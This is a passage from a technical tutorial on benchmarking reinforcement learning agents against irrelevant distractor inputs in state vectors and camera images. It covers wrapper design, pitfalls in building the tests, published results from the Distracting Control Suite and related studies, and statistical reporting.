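Each P_k is a random reordering of the inputs. A new one was applied after every million steps, and the agent was not told. Training lasted four million steps at 95% noise, which gives HalfCheetah 340 inputs. After each shuffle, on average, fewer than one of its 17 real features lands in a position that held a real feature before (17 × 17 / 340 = 0.85). The agent therefore has to start using inputs it had learned to ignore, which tests whether it can revise what it has learned.

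Shuffling the inputs can lower return even without distractors, because a network that has learned to read the hip angle from its third input will fail when the knee angle arrives there. A drop in return right after a shuffle therefore may not be due to the distractors. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should shuffle the oracle agent's 17 inputs at the same times. SAC and TD3 also learn from a replay buffer of past experience, and after a shuffle the old entries have their inputs in the wrong order. The experimenter should either clear the buffer for both agents or keep it for both.

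### A wrapper in pseudocode

A wrapper is a piece of code that sits between the task and the agent and changes what the agent observes. A single wrapper can produce all of these distractors:

```
setup(task, process, seed):
    rng = new_random_generator(seed)      # separate from the task's own

reset():
    t = 0
    s = task.reset()
    x = process.start(rng)                # a random start, not always zero
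    return join(s, x)

step(a):
    s, reward, ended = task.step(a)       # the task never receives x
    t = t + 1
    x = process.next(x, a, t, rng)
    return join(s, x), reward, ended
```

`process` holds one of the formulas above. `join` appends x to s and can then apply a projection or a shuffle. For the oracle agent, `join` returns s alone, and everything else stays the same.

### Construction errors and how to detect them

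Distractors on the wrong scale can make the test too easy. If the real readings vary by about 10 and the distractors by 0.01, the distractors will barely affect the agent. A filter that ranks inputs by variance, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compare, would also separate them perfectly without learning anything about the task. To check for this problem, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to tell real inputs from added ones by their mean, spread and speed of change. If the distractors are meant to imitate real features, the classifier should do no better than chance. The experimenter should check the first step of an episode separately, because a robot that always starts in the same pose gives nearly the same readings each time, while a distractor with a random start does not.

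Random number generators can link a distractor to the task. Suppose the simulator pushes a robot with a random gust of wind at each step, and the distractor's generator starts from the same seed but runs one draw ahead. The distractor then reveals the next gust, and the agent can prepare for it. Sharing a single generator causes a milder problem. Each draw for a distractor changes the simulator's later draws, so the oracle agent and the full-observation agent no longer get the same starting positions, even with the same seed. MDP Playground's *Source code for mdp_playground.envs.rl_toy_env* sets separate seeds for the relevant and irrelevant parts.

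Distractors can also reveal the time step. If the wrapper resets its generator to the same seed at the start of every episode, the same sequence of values repeats, and each value identifies its step. An oscillator that always starts at the same point in its cycle has a similar effect. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process that always starts at zero gives a weaker clue, because its values spread out over time. With ρ = 0.95 and σ = 1, their standard deviation is 0.31 after one step and then rises toward 1. The experimenter can check for this by training a model to predict the step number from the distractors alone. The model should do better than guessing only if the distractors are meant to track time.

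A distractor must not be able to end the episode or affect how the relevant part moves. The code for the continuous tasks in MDP Playground lets irrelevant coordinates affect the relevant ones in two ways. If any component of the action is outside the allowed range, the environment cancels the whole action, so an invalid action on an irrelevant coordinate stops the relevant ones from moving too. The environment also resets the velocity of every coordinate to zero when any one of them hits the edge of the space. This is harmless in the default setting, where each action sets the velocity afresh, but when actions set the acceleration, an irrelevant coordinate that hits the edge stops the relevant ones.

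The replay test from the earlier checklist can find such links if the second run changes the irrelevant actions as well as the distractors. The runs need to include invalid actions and collisions with every edge, because a short run from the middle of the space would have missed both weaknesses above.

Even in a state vector, distractors can hide information the agent needs for the task if the wrapper overwrites a real reading, cuts the vector off at a fixed length, or divides the whole vector by its norm, which makes every real reading depend on the distractors. The experimenter should confirm that the original state s can be recovered from the observation, exactly if the wrapper only appends numbers and up to rounding error if it mixes them.

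Two further checks use trained agents. The first takes a trained oracle agent and widens its first layer to accept the distractors, with a weight of zero on each. If the wrapper applies a projection, the new first layer must also undo it. This agent should earn the same return with distractors as the original agent earned without them. If it earns less, the wrapper has damaged the task. The second check trains one agent on the distractors alone and another on a constant input. If the task has a time limit, both agents also receive the time as an input. If the agent with the distractors earns more, the distractors carry information about the task. This does not always disqualify them, since a distractor that responds to actions may give the agent a crude record of what it has done. The experimenter should still be able to explain where the information comes from.

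## Adding distractions to images

An agent that receives a list of numbers can ignore a distractor by giving that input a weight of zero. This doesn't work for camera images, because the same pixel may show the robot in one frame and the wall behind it in the next. The network has to recognize the robot wherever it appears before it can ignore the rest. It may be too small to do this against every background, so a score below the oracle agent's no longer proves that the agent failed to learn a policy its network could represent.

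Images also make it easier for a distractor to hide information the agent needs for the task. Anything drawn in front of the robot covers part of it, and even a video playing behind the robot can obscure its outline, as when a dark leg passes in front of a dark car. To check for this, an experimenter can train a separate network to predict the true state, first from clean images and then from distracted ones. If the error stays higher on distracted images however much data the network gets, part of any lost return may be unavoidable.

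Irrelevant pixels can far outnumber relevant ones. An 84 × 84 image has 7,056 pixels. If the robot covers 400 of them, the other 6,656 outnumber the robot's pixels by about 17 to 1. If the camera moves back to 1.3 times its original distance, the robot shrinks to 400 / 1.3² ≈ 237 pixels and the ratio rises to about 29 to 1. These ratios are not directly comparable with those for state vectors, because neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to change together, while the distractors in a state vector may all vary separately.

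### Natural video behind a task

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, put footage of moving cars behind Atari video games and simulated robots. For the games, the procedure at each step is roughly as follows:

1. The game advances and produces a color frame and a reward.
2. A filter marks every pure black pixel as background. Most of the games they chose have black backgrounds.
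3. A frame from a randomly chosen video fills the marked pixels. Consecutive video frames follow one another, which keeps the motion smooth.
4. The program shrinks the picture to 84 × 84 pixels, turns it gray and stacks it with the three frames before it, so that the agent can detect movement.

The video never enters the rules of the game, so the rewards and transitions stay the same. The filter is crude, however, because video will also show through any black part of a relevant object. With a simulated robot, the renderer knows which pixels the robot covers and can supply an exact mask:

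```
image = mask · robot + (1 − mask) · video
```

The mask is 1 where the robot covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere.

In some Atari games the distracting video made the agents fail completely, and in others their scores fell only slightly. It made little difference in the robot tasks, but those tasks turned out to be a poor test of whether agents ignore distractions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entire image with random noise, two algorithms still learned policies as good as those trained on real images. The agents had learned movements that work without visual input, which engineers call open-loop control. Such an agent would pass any test with visual distractors, so the experimenter also needs to train an agent on images that contain no useful information and check that it does badly.

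### The Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, with returns between 0 and 1,000. Originally, the camera, lighting and background never vary. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of visual change to six of the tasks without changing the physics.

- **Background.** At the start of each episode, the program picks a random video and a random frame from it, and projects it onto the sky surrounding the scene. When the video reaches its end it plays in reverse, which avoids sudden cuts. The floor becomes partly or fully transparent in most tasks to reveal more of the video.
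- **Color.** The red, green and blue values of every object shift by a random amount, up to a limit β.
- **Camera.** The camera moves around the robot, tilts sideways and changes its distance, within limits that also depend on a difficulty β between 0 and 1:

```
largest change in each angle = 90° · β
distance = between (1 − 0.5β) and (1 + 1.5β) times the original
```

In the static version of each distraction, the program makes one random choice per episode. In the dynamic version, the video plays and the colors and camera drift from frame to frame. The easy benchmark combines all three distractions, using four videos and β = 0.1, which lets the camera turn by up to 9 degrees. The medium benchmark uses eight videos and β = 0.2, which raises the limit to 18 degrees. A "blind" version of the medium benchmark points the camera backwards, so the agent sees nothing relevant.

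Stone and colleagues tested SAC and QT-Opt, each with and without RAD, which trains the agent on randomly cropped copies of the images. QT-Opt learns action-values and searches for the action with the highest value. The table gives average returns over the six tasks after 500,000 steps.

| | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
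| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

In 2021, even the small changes in the easy benchmark removed more than half of the return, though newer methods score far higher on it. In the medium dynamic setting, the 2021 agents barely outperformed the blind ones. The distractions also changed how the methods ranked. With cropping, SAC and QT-Opt were about equal on clean images, but QT-Opt did better on the easy benchmark.

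Some distractions did much more harm than others. Stone and colleagues tested agents trained on clean images, adding one distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a color difficulty of 0.6, but at a camera difficulty of only 0.2. Blending less than 10% video into the original sky background also halved their score. Training with the distractions present helped most with backgrounds and hardly at all with colors.

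Combining distractions did more damage than their separate effects would suggest. In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its clean score when only the camera varied, 97% when only the colors varied, and 87% when only the background did. If each distraction removed its share independently, the agent would keep

```
0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68
```

of its clean score with all three present. It actually kept 0.42. In the medium dynamic setting the prediction was 0.39 and the result was 0.13. A blind agent still collects some reward, which should hold the combined score above the prediction, so the true interaction is probably stronger than these figures indicate. One possible explanation is that an agent can use fixed surroundings to work out where the camera is, and the video takes those surroundings away. In any case, passing a test on each distraction separately is weak evidence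 that an agent can handle them together.

### Irrelevant content and changed viewpoint

An agent can ignore the pixels of a background video, but it needs the pixels of a recolored robot because they still show where the robot is. It therefore has to recognize the same shape in a different color. Color also becomes relevant if the task depends on it, such as picking up a red cup.

A changed viewpoint alters how the agent has to read the relevant pixels. Suppose a camera faces the cart and pole from the side and tilts by some angle. The pole's lean in the image is then

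```
apparent lean = true lean − camera tilt
```

with both angles measured in the same direction, because tilting the camera one way turns the image the other way. In the easy setting, a pole that looks upright could really be leaning by 9 degrees. An agent that ignored the tilt would push the cart the wrong way or not at all. It has to measure the pole against something else in the picture, such as the cart, and correct for the tilt. Once it has done so, its final representation no longer needs to include the camera's position.

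Camera movement causes a similar problem. If the camera drifts right, a stationary ball appears to drift left, so an agent that estimates speed by comparing frames has to subtract the camera's motion.

The camera's position can be relevant even though it affects neither the reward nor the physics, because it can help the agent infer the robot's state, which the agent doesn't observe directly. If the image always contains enough to work out both the robot's state and the camera's position, the best achievable return is unchanged. If the image shows only the pole, the agent cannot tell whether the pole is leaning or the camera is tilted, and the best return may fall. An experimenter can test whether the agent is missing this information by training another agent that also receives the camera's position as numbers. If the second agent does better, the position was useful, and the original agent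 either could not work it out from the images or had not learned to.

When the camera is mounted on the robot, the viewpoint is part of the relevant state. In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) had a small wheeled robot find its way across a furnished room past two televisions playing random videos. The videos were irrelevant, but the robot could tell where it was from how the furniture shifted in view.

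Some parts of the scenery are also relevant. Stone and colleagues kept the floor opaque for the running and walking robots because it matters to those tasks. Shadows are harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues count them as irrelevant because they don't affect the physics or the reward, although the robot's movements change them. But a shadow can reveal the position of a leg that the body hides from the camera, so removing it could deprive the agent of information.

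### Still images, video and noise

Backgrounds also differ in how they change over time, which affects the shortcuts available to an agent.

| Background | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|
| One image for all of training | The background pixels never change, so the network can learn that one picture and treat any difference from it as the robot |
| A new image each episode | With a fixed camera, only the robot and the objects it moves change between frames |
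| Video | Each frame resembles the last, and the agent can memorize a small set of videos |
| A random image at every step | The robot moves smoothly while the background jumps |
| Independent noise in every pixel | Neighboring noise values average out, while the robot keeps its shape |

If a video starts from the same frame in every episode, the agent can use it to tell how much time has passed, just as it can with a repeated sequence of numbers in a state vector. If the program always pairs a starting position or goal with the same still image, the agent can use the image to identify that position or goal. Choosing the starting frame and the still image at random, independently of the task, prevents both problems.

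Luo and colleagues found pixel noise the hardest of six backgrounds across 14 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and they call for further study of why. Pixel noise seems as if it should be easy to remove, because averaging a block of 4 × 4 pixels reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. Most earlier work on the methods they tested had used gray video, which was not much harder than a clean background for SAC.

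Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order in the four Atari games where they compared noise and video. Agents did best on a black background, worse with noise and worst with video. In Amidar, PPO did almost as well with noise as without it, but its score collapsed with video. The studies used different tasks and algorithms, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The order of processing might also matter, because Zhang and colleagues probably added the noise before shrinking the frames, since their filter detects black in the original colors, and shrinking would have averaged some of the noise away. It seems unsafe to assume that a ranking of backgrounds by difficulty in one set-up will hold in another.

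### Indoor scenes and recorded data

Realistic ManiSkill, which Zhu and colleagues built, uses many still backgrounds, whereas video distractions use a few moving ones. A simulated robot arm lifts a cube, pushes a cube or turns a faucet in front of scenes from Matterport3D, a dataset of real interiors. The tasks are difficult because the same gripper position looks different in every room.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* gives the settings for a recent version with two of the tasks. The program picks one of 88 room scenes at the start of each episode and keeps it for all 100 actions. The agent trained for about 100,000 steps, or 1,000 episodes, which is roughly 11 episodes per scene. Training and testing use the same 88 scenes, so a high return does not show that the agent could work in a new one.

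All of these tests let the agent collect its own experience, but in offline reinforcement learning it has to learn from recordings. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) is a benchmark for this offline setting. It includes a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, each with no distractors, static distractors or dynamic distractors. The distractors are changes of color and camera, and computer-generated scenes of falling objects. Each dataset has a million steps, and the recorded policies range from random to expert. In other tasks, a four-legged robot moves through mazes whose walls and floors vary in texture and color.

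The policies that produced the recordings were trained on the robot's state and did not receive images as input. Their actions therefore don't depend on the distractors, so the recordings avoid the misleading correlation that would arise if an agent turned left whenever a duck appeared.

Every image in the benchmark comes with the matching state, so researchers can train one agent on images and another on states from the same recordings. A performance gap between the two agents can come from the distractors or from the difficulty of learning from images. Ortiz and colleagues separated these causes by also using images without distractors. When agents learned to copy the recorded actions, the gap was minimal without distractors and much wider with dynamic ones, so the distractors caused most of the wider gap.

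### Settings to report

Results on the Distracting Control Suite can be impossible to compare across papers because studies set it up differently. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) used a random background frame at every step and kept the camera and colors fixed. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* used smoothly playing background video and also varied the camera and colors. DreamerV3 scored higher in *TaskSense* on the walking task (738 versus 547) but lower on the cart and pole (125 versus 339), so neither version was harder on both tasks. The studies also differed in image size and in how often the agent could choose a new action.

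A report of results should therefore state:

- **The observation:** the image size, the number of stacked frames, and whether the agent sees color. Luo and colleagues note that some papers illustrate color backgrounds although their experiments used gray ones.
- **The distractions:** which ones are present, how strong they are, and whether they change within an episode.
- **The background:** its source, the number of images or videos, the order of the frames, and which parts of the scene it replaces.
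- **The test set:** whether the agent meets the training backgrounds again or new ones.
- **The training budget:** the number of simulator steps and how many of them each action lasts. On the cart and pole, Stone and colleagues repeated every action for eight steps, so 500,000 steps gave the agent 62,500 decisions. Islam and Huber repeated actions for two steps, which gives 250,000.
- **Changes the training method makes to images:** in the easy dynamic setting, random cropping alone raised SAC's average from 98 to 270.
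- **Reference scores:** the return of the same algorithm on clean images, and the return of an agent that cannot see the task.

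## Running the comparison and reading the returns

The experimenter trains the oracle agent and the full-observation agent several times each, because chance strongly affects how well a run turns out.

### The protocol

1. Train the oracle agent and confirm that it learns the task.
2. Train the full-observation agent with several distractor counts, from a few to many times the number of relevant dimensions.
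3. Pause training at regular intervals and measure the return of each agent over fresh episodes.
4. Divide the full-observation agent's return by the oracle agent's to get the share of return it kept.

Each control removes a different alternative explanation for a gap between the agents.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same algorithm, settings and network | The learners differ, and not just their observations |
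| Same number of steps and network updates | One agent had more practice |
| An extra oracle agent whose added inputs are always zero | The wider first layer changes learning by itself |
| A blind agent, which receives a constant input | The task can be done without observations, so any agent would pass |
| New distractor draws for each seed | The result depends on one unusual set of distractors |
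| Several distractor counts | The result holds only at the count the experimenter happened to pick |

The comparison needs the zero-input oracle because many programs start a layer with smaller weights when it has more inputs. If 50 distractors expand an observation from 17 to 67 numbers, a common rule divides the starting weights by √(67/17), or about 2. The real readings then have about half their usual influence at the start, whatever the distractors contain.

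A blind agent's score also provides a baseline. Suppose the blind agent scores 50 on a task where the oracle agent scores 472 and the full-observation agent scores 113. The full-observation agent earns 113/472, or 24%, of the oracle's return. Subtracting the blind agent's score from both gives (113 − 50)/(472 − 50), so the full-observation agent earns 15% of the return that depends on observing anything.

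Tuning is harder to equalize. If both agents use settings chosen on the clean task, the comparison measures the effect of adding distractors to an existing system. If the experimenter tunes each agent separately with equal effort, it measures what the algorithm can achieve. Both are reasonable, but a report should state which it used. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and evaluating on separate ones, since settings can overfit the seeds used to choose them. Reporting results on tuning seeds for one agent and on fresh seeds for the other would favor the first.

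### Why final returns are not enough

A learning curve, which plots return against training steps, can distinguish two agents with the same final return. Suppose that two full-observation agents both score 110 after 300,000 steps. One has been improving steadily and might match the oracle agent by a million steps, so it needs more training time. The other has been stuck at 110 since step 50,000 and probably needs a different method.

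A curve also shows how much the result depends on when training stopped. If the oracle agent levels off early, a longer training budget gives the full-observation agent more time to catch up. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises choosing the number of steps to reflect either early learning or the ability to learn the optimal policy, rather than simply copying the number from earlier work. A useful summary is the number of steps each agent takes to reach, say, 80% of the oracle agent's final return.

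### How to report uncertainty

The sample size is the number of training runs. Five runs with ten evaluation episodes each give 50 returns, but those returns come from only five trained agents.

With five runs, a standard deviation converts to a 95% confidence interval for the average as follows:

```
average ± 2.78 · SD / √5  ≈  average ± 1.24 · SD
```

A confidence interval shows the uncertainty in the average, and it can be narrow even when individual runs differ widely. For readers who care how a single agent will behave, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests plotting individual runs or reporting a tolerance interval, which is meant to contain a stated proportion of all runs. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent with automatically selected inputs averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 375. One run near 940 and four near 10 would give about these figures,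 although no run would be close to the average.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average confidence interval was about four times as wide with two seeds as with five, and further seeds brought little improvement on most tasks. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, concludes that a bootstrapped interval, which is computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, needs at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task to be trustworthy. These findings are compatible, because a narrow interval can still miss the true value. If one run in five fails completely, a sample of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including no failures, and resampling those runs will never produce one.

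Five seeds are adequate for detecting a collapse, but not for deciding whether distractors cost 5% or 15% of the return.

### A benchmark with six control tasks

Liu and colleagues applied this comparison to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using state vectors. They trained SAC for 300,000 steps with the same settings and five seeds per agent. They ran three tasks with each of 6, 50 and 100 distractors, and the other three with only 50. The task names combine a robot and a goal. For example, `cartpole_swingup` starts with the pole hanging down, and `finger_spin` requires a finger to keep a hinged object spinning.

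The table gives average returns with standard deviations. "Ratio" is the number of distractors per relevant dimension.

| Task (relevant dimensions) | Distractors | Ratio | Full-observation | Oracle | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `walker_walk` (24) | 6 | 0.25 | 857 ± 139 | 785 ± 128 | 109% |
| | 50 | 2.1 | 902 ± 26 | 785 ± 128 | 115% |
| | 100 | 4.2 | 414 ± 144 | 785 ± 128 | 53% |
| `cheetah_run` (17) | 6 | 0.35 | 508 ± 39 | 472 ± 35 | 108% |
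| | 50 | 2.9 | 113 ± 34 | 472 ± 35 | 24% |
| | 100 | 5.9 | 63 ± 12 | 472 ± 35 | 13% |
| `reacher_hard` (6) | 6 | 1.0 | 748 ± 125 | 925 ± 75 | 81% |
| | 50 | 8.3 | 12 ± 7 | 925 ± 75 | 1% |
| | 100 | 16.7 | 8 ± 4 | 925 ± 75 | 1% |
| `finger_spin` (9) | 50 | 5.6 | 365 ± 13 | 775 ± 181 | 47% |
| `cartpole_swingup` (5) | 50 | 10 | 725 ± 48 | 821 ± 35 | 88% |
| `hopper_hop` (15) | 50 | 3.3 | 0 ± 1 | 6 ± 8 | not meaningful |

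With 50 distractors, the walker shows no loss, the cheetah loses three quarters of its return, and the reacher loses almost all of its return. The cheetah's loss of 359 has a 95% interval of roughly 310 to 410, so five seeds are enough to establish it.

The walker's apparent gain is much less certain, because the interval for the difference runs from about −40 to 275 and so includes zero. All three walker shares are also divided by the oracle agent's average, so they are too high if its five runs happened to score low. This seems likely, because the full-observation agent reached 902 and no distractor helps with walking. Measured against 902, the walker with 100 distractors kept 46% of the return instead of 53%.

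The walker's return falls from 902 with 50 distractors to 414 with 100. This is the best evidence here that the number of distractors matters, because the mix of distractor types changes much less between 50 and 100 than between 6 and 50.

TD3 also lost return when Liu and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with 100 distractors. On the cheetah task, it earned 16% of the oracle agent's return, close to SAC's 13%, but on the walker task it earned only 18%, compared with 53% for SAC. The researchers suggest that TD3 is more sensitive because it lacks SAC's bonus for varied actions, though they did not test this.

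### The ratio of irrelevant to relevant dimensions

Fifty distractors amount to about two per relevant dimension for the walker but more than eight for the reacher. Liu and colleagues argue that this ratio predicts failure better than the number of distractors does, and that performance starts to drop sharply at roughly three distractors per relevant dimension.

To examine the ratio more closely, they trained agents on the walker, cheetah and reacher with 6, 24, 50, 100 and 150 distractors, using three seeds each. The reacher had already collapsed with 24 distractors, a ratio of 4. The cheetah declined from 24 onward, a ratio of 1.4. The walker coped with 50 and collapsed at 100, so its limit is between 2.1 and 4.2. The 3 to 1 figure is therefore a rough midpoint for three tasks.

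They then fitted a power law to the 13 points with at least as many distractors as relevant dimensions. The curve crosses 50% near a ratio of 1.7, so it can be written approximately as

```
share kept = 0.5 · (ratio / 1.7)^(−1.71)
```

Each doubling of the ratio multiplies the share by 2^(−1.71), or 0.31. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 1.08 to 2.23, so a doubling could reduce the share to between 47% and 21% of its previous value. Liu and colleagues present the curve as a description of their data, not a general law.

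Comparing it with the main benchmark shows why this caution is justified.

| Task and distractors | Ratio | Share from the curve | Share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `walker_walk`, 50 | 2.1 | 35% | 115% |
| `cheetah_run`, 50 | 2.9 | 20% | 24% |
| `walker_walk`, 100 | 4.2 | 11% | 53% |
| `finger_spin`, 50 | 5.6 | 7% | 47% |
| `cheetah_run`, 100 | 5.9 | 6% | 13% |
| `reacher_hard`, 50 | 8.3 | 3% | 1% |
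| `cartpole_swingup`, 50 | 10 | 2% | 88% |
| `reacher_hard`, 100 | 16.7 | 1% | 1% |

The curve's predictions are close for the cheetah with 50 distractors and for the reacher, but far too low for the walker. The finger and cartpole rows are the most informative because neither task was used to fit the curve. Both tasks kept far more return than the curve predicts, and the cartpole lost very little despite having one of the highest ratios.

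Each task has a fixed number of relevant dimensions, so adding distractors also raises the ratio of distractors to relevant dimensions. Comparing tasks could help show whether the number or the ratio matters, but tasks differ in many other ways. An experimenter could instead give the agent extra copies of each relevant reading, which would lower the ratio without changing the task or the number of distractors.

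Tasks also differ in how often they give reward. Luo and colleagues trained SAC on two versions of the cartpole task with the same physics and 32 distractors. In the ordinary version, the reward rises gradually as the pole approaches upright. In the sparse version, the agent gets a reward only when the pole is nearly upright. When they raised the distractors' standard deviation from 0.2 to 8, the average return fell only from 867 to 858 in the ordinary version, but from 824 to 0 in the sparse version. The ratio was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. Frequent reward may also have protected performance on cartpole in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, whereas `reacher_hard` gives reward only when the arm reaches its small target.

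### When the oracle agent also fails

In `hopper_hop`, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The oracle agent averaged a return of 6 out of a possible 1,000, and the full-observation agent averaged 0. SAC did not learn to hop within 300,000 steps with either set of observations, so the 100% relative drop in return does not show how distractors affect an agent that can hop.

A different algorithm can make the task informative. SimSR, one of the methods Luo and colleagues tested, averaged a return of 251 on the same task with two noise dimensions and 245 with 128, so the added dimensions barely lowered its return.

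Liu and colleagues use the two agents, along with a third whose inputs their own intervention test selected, to divide results into three cases.

| Oracle agent | Full-observation agent | Diagnosis | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the task | Does about as well | These distractors do little harm | Add more distractors or harder types |
| Learns the task | Does much worse | Distractors are the bottleneck | Filter the inputs or change how the agent learns its representation |
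| Fails | Fails | The problem lies elsewhere | Fix the oracle agent before testing distractors |

In the third case, Liu and colleagues point to exploration or reward design. Poor tuning or too little training would produce the same pattern, so the experimenter should try a longer run and another algorithm before redesigning the task.

The first case is convincing only if a blind agent does badly. Many results fall between the cases. The finger agent kept 47% of its return, so the distractors seriously hindered learning but did not prevent it. If the full-observation agent clearly beats the oracle agent, the distractors may be leaking information, or the oracle may lack a feature it needs.

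### A conflicting result

Luo and colleagues found a much milder effect from adding irrelevant dimensions. They tested seven methods, including SAC, on 20 tasks with state vectors, adding between 2 and 128 dimensions of independent Gaussian noise. They ran 12 seeds for each combination and averaged ten evaluations taken around step two million. Average return fell only moderately as they added more noise dimensions, and it hardly fell for the best methods.

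Their tasks include all six used by Liu and colleagues, so SAC's results can be compared directly. Luo and colleagues had no agent with zero noise dimensions in this experiment, so the shares below are relative to the agent with two noise dimensions. This could hide a small loss caused by those two.

| Task | 2 noise dimensions | 64 | 128 | Share kept, 2 to 128 | Share kept in Liu and colleagues |
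|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `walker_walk` | 946 | 940 | 911 | 96% | 53% (100 distractors) |
| `cheetah_run` | 699 | 598 | 577 | 83% | 13% (100) |
| `reacher_hard` | 784 | 904 | 693 | 88% | 1% (100) |
| `finger_spin` | 969 | 837 | 657 | 68% | 47% (50) |
| `cartpole_swingup` | 863 | 856 | 854 | 99% | 88% (50) |
| `hopper_hop` | 53 | 2 | 0.1 | 0% | not meaningful |

The number of distractors cannot explain the disagreement, because Luo and colleagues used more of them. The ratio of distractors to relevant dimensions cannot explain it either. With 128 noise dimensions, the reacher has 21 distractors for each relevant dimension. The power law predicts that it would keep less than 1% of its return at that ratio, but it kept 88%.

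The size of the noise doesn't seem to explain it either. In Liu and colleagues' cheetah task, the reference scale for distractors is 1.35, so 100 of them have a combined variance of roughly 100 × 1.35², or 182. Luo and colleagues' noisiest setting had 32 noise dimensions with a standard deviation of 8, for a combined variance of 2,048. SAC still averaged 579 on the cheetah in that setting, compared with 674 in the least noisy one.

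Layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the numbers in a representation to a standard average and spread, can make an agent more robust. When Luo and colleagues added it to SAC's encoder in the loudest setting, the average return rose on five of six tasks, for example from 178 to 496 on `finger_turn_hard`, and fell on `walker_run`. But the SAC results in the table above come from an encoder without LayerNorm, so it can't explain why these agents did better than Liu and colleagues' agents.

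One of the two explanations that remain plausible is the type of distractor. Luo and colleagues' noise takes an unrelated value at every step, while most of Liu and colleagues' distractors change smoothly and many of them imitate real readings. An input that never resembles anything useful for two steps in a row might be easier for a network to ignore.

The studies also differ in training. Luo and colleagues trained for almost seven times as many steps and appear to have reused each piece of experience far less. Their settings give 0.2 network updates per step with 128 samples each, or about 26 samples for every new step. Liu and colleagues used 256 samples per update, and their software makes one update per step by default. If they kept that default, their agents replayed old experience about ten times as heavily, which gives a network more opportunity to memorize accidental patterns in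 the distractors. Luo and colleagues also repeated each action for two to eight simulator steps, while Liu and colleagues do not list action repeat among their hyperparameters.

Luo and colleagues provide direct evidence that the form of the distractors matters when training stays the same. In a separate experiment on six tasks, they used an invertible random matrix to mix the real readings with 32 noise dimensions. All seven methods performed worse as the noise grew stronger, even with LayerNorm.

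A calculation shows why mixing makes loud noise so much harder to ignore. Take a cartpole with five readings, each with a variance of 1, and 32 noise dimensions with a standard deviation of 8. If the matrix entries average zero, the readings contribute on average

```
5 / (5 + 32 · 8²)  ≈  0.24%
```

of the variance of each mixed input. With a standard deviation of 0.2, they contribute about 80%. Without mixing, five of the inputs contain the readings with no noise at all, however loud the others are. After mixing, the agent has to learn weights that cancel the noise precisely.

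This shows that the number of distractors is not enough to predict their difficulty, but it doesn't establish that smooth or imitative distractors caused the collapses in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where the inputs were not mixed. Independent noise can also hurt performance, as it did for SAC on the sparse cartpole task and for the humanoid that Grooten and colleagues trained with thousands of useless inputs. Averaging over 20 tasks can make a collapse on some of them look like a moderate decline.

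An experimenter could separate the effects of distractor type and training budget by training the same SAC agent with independent noise and with imitative distractors, each for 300,000 steps and for two million, while keeping the number of distractors and the updates per step fixed. Liu and colleagues report that a 300,000-step run takes about 27 minutes on one processor core. With three tasks, five seeds and an oracle agent for each budget, the whole experiment would take roughly 155 core-hours, a little over half of what they used for their paper.

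## Why agents fail to ignore irrelevant features

A network could ignore the distractors in a state vector by giving them zero weight, but training often fails to find those weights. Some of the causes affect any learner with limited data, while others arise only in reinforcement learning. Researchers have proved theorems about several of these causes, though mostly for learners much simpler than a deep agent.

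### Tables with too many entries

Each irrelevant variable with 8 values multiplies the number of entries in a table of action-values by 8, so three of them turn 64 entries into 32,768. When an agent learns the value of one entry, it learns nothing about the others. Guo and Brunskill note that the amount of experience tabular algorithms need grows at least linearly with the number of states, and therefore exponentially with the number of features.

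They also explain why a learner cannot safely drop every feature that seems useless. In their example, a task has five on/off features. The first four are much more likely to switch on when the fifth is on, but the fifth switches on only after a rare combination of the others. An agent that has only seen the fifth feature off cannot tell whether it matters. Their algorithm therefore eliminates features provisionally and reconsiders them as it allows for more complicated dynamics. Its guarantee assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that an oversimplified model of a feature gives noticeably different predictions from a somewhat larger one.

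The growth in table size is proved, but it does not carry over directly to deep agents. Even if each of the 128 noise dimensions in Luo and colleagues' experiments had only two values, there would be about 3 × 10^38 combinations, yet SAC kept most of its return on several tasks. A network applies the same weights to every combination, so what it learns about the relevant part s at one value of the distractor x can help at other values.

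### Chance correlations

An irrelevant input can look useful to a network by chance. In 100 independent samples, the correlation between an irrelevant input and the target is typically about 0.1, positive or negative. Among 50 such inputs, the strongest correlation is typically about 0.25. A network that fits the data closely gives these inputs some weight, which adds error to its predictions on new data.

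For linear regression, the size of this error has an exact formula. Let the target be a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise with variance σ², and let the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero. If least squares estimates the weights from n independent samples, its average squared error on new data exceeds the unavoidable σ² by

```
excess error = σ² · d / (n − d − 1)
```

To derive this, let X be the table of inputs, with one row per sample, and Σ their covariance matrix. The errors in the fitted weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and for normal inputs the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Multiplying by Σ gives the effect of these errors on a new prediction. Σ and Σ⁻¹ cancel, leaving a d × d identity matrix whose diagonal adds up to d.

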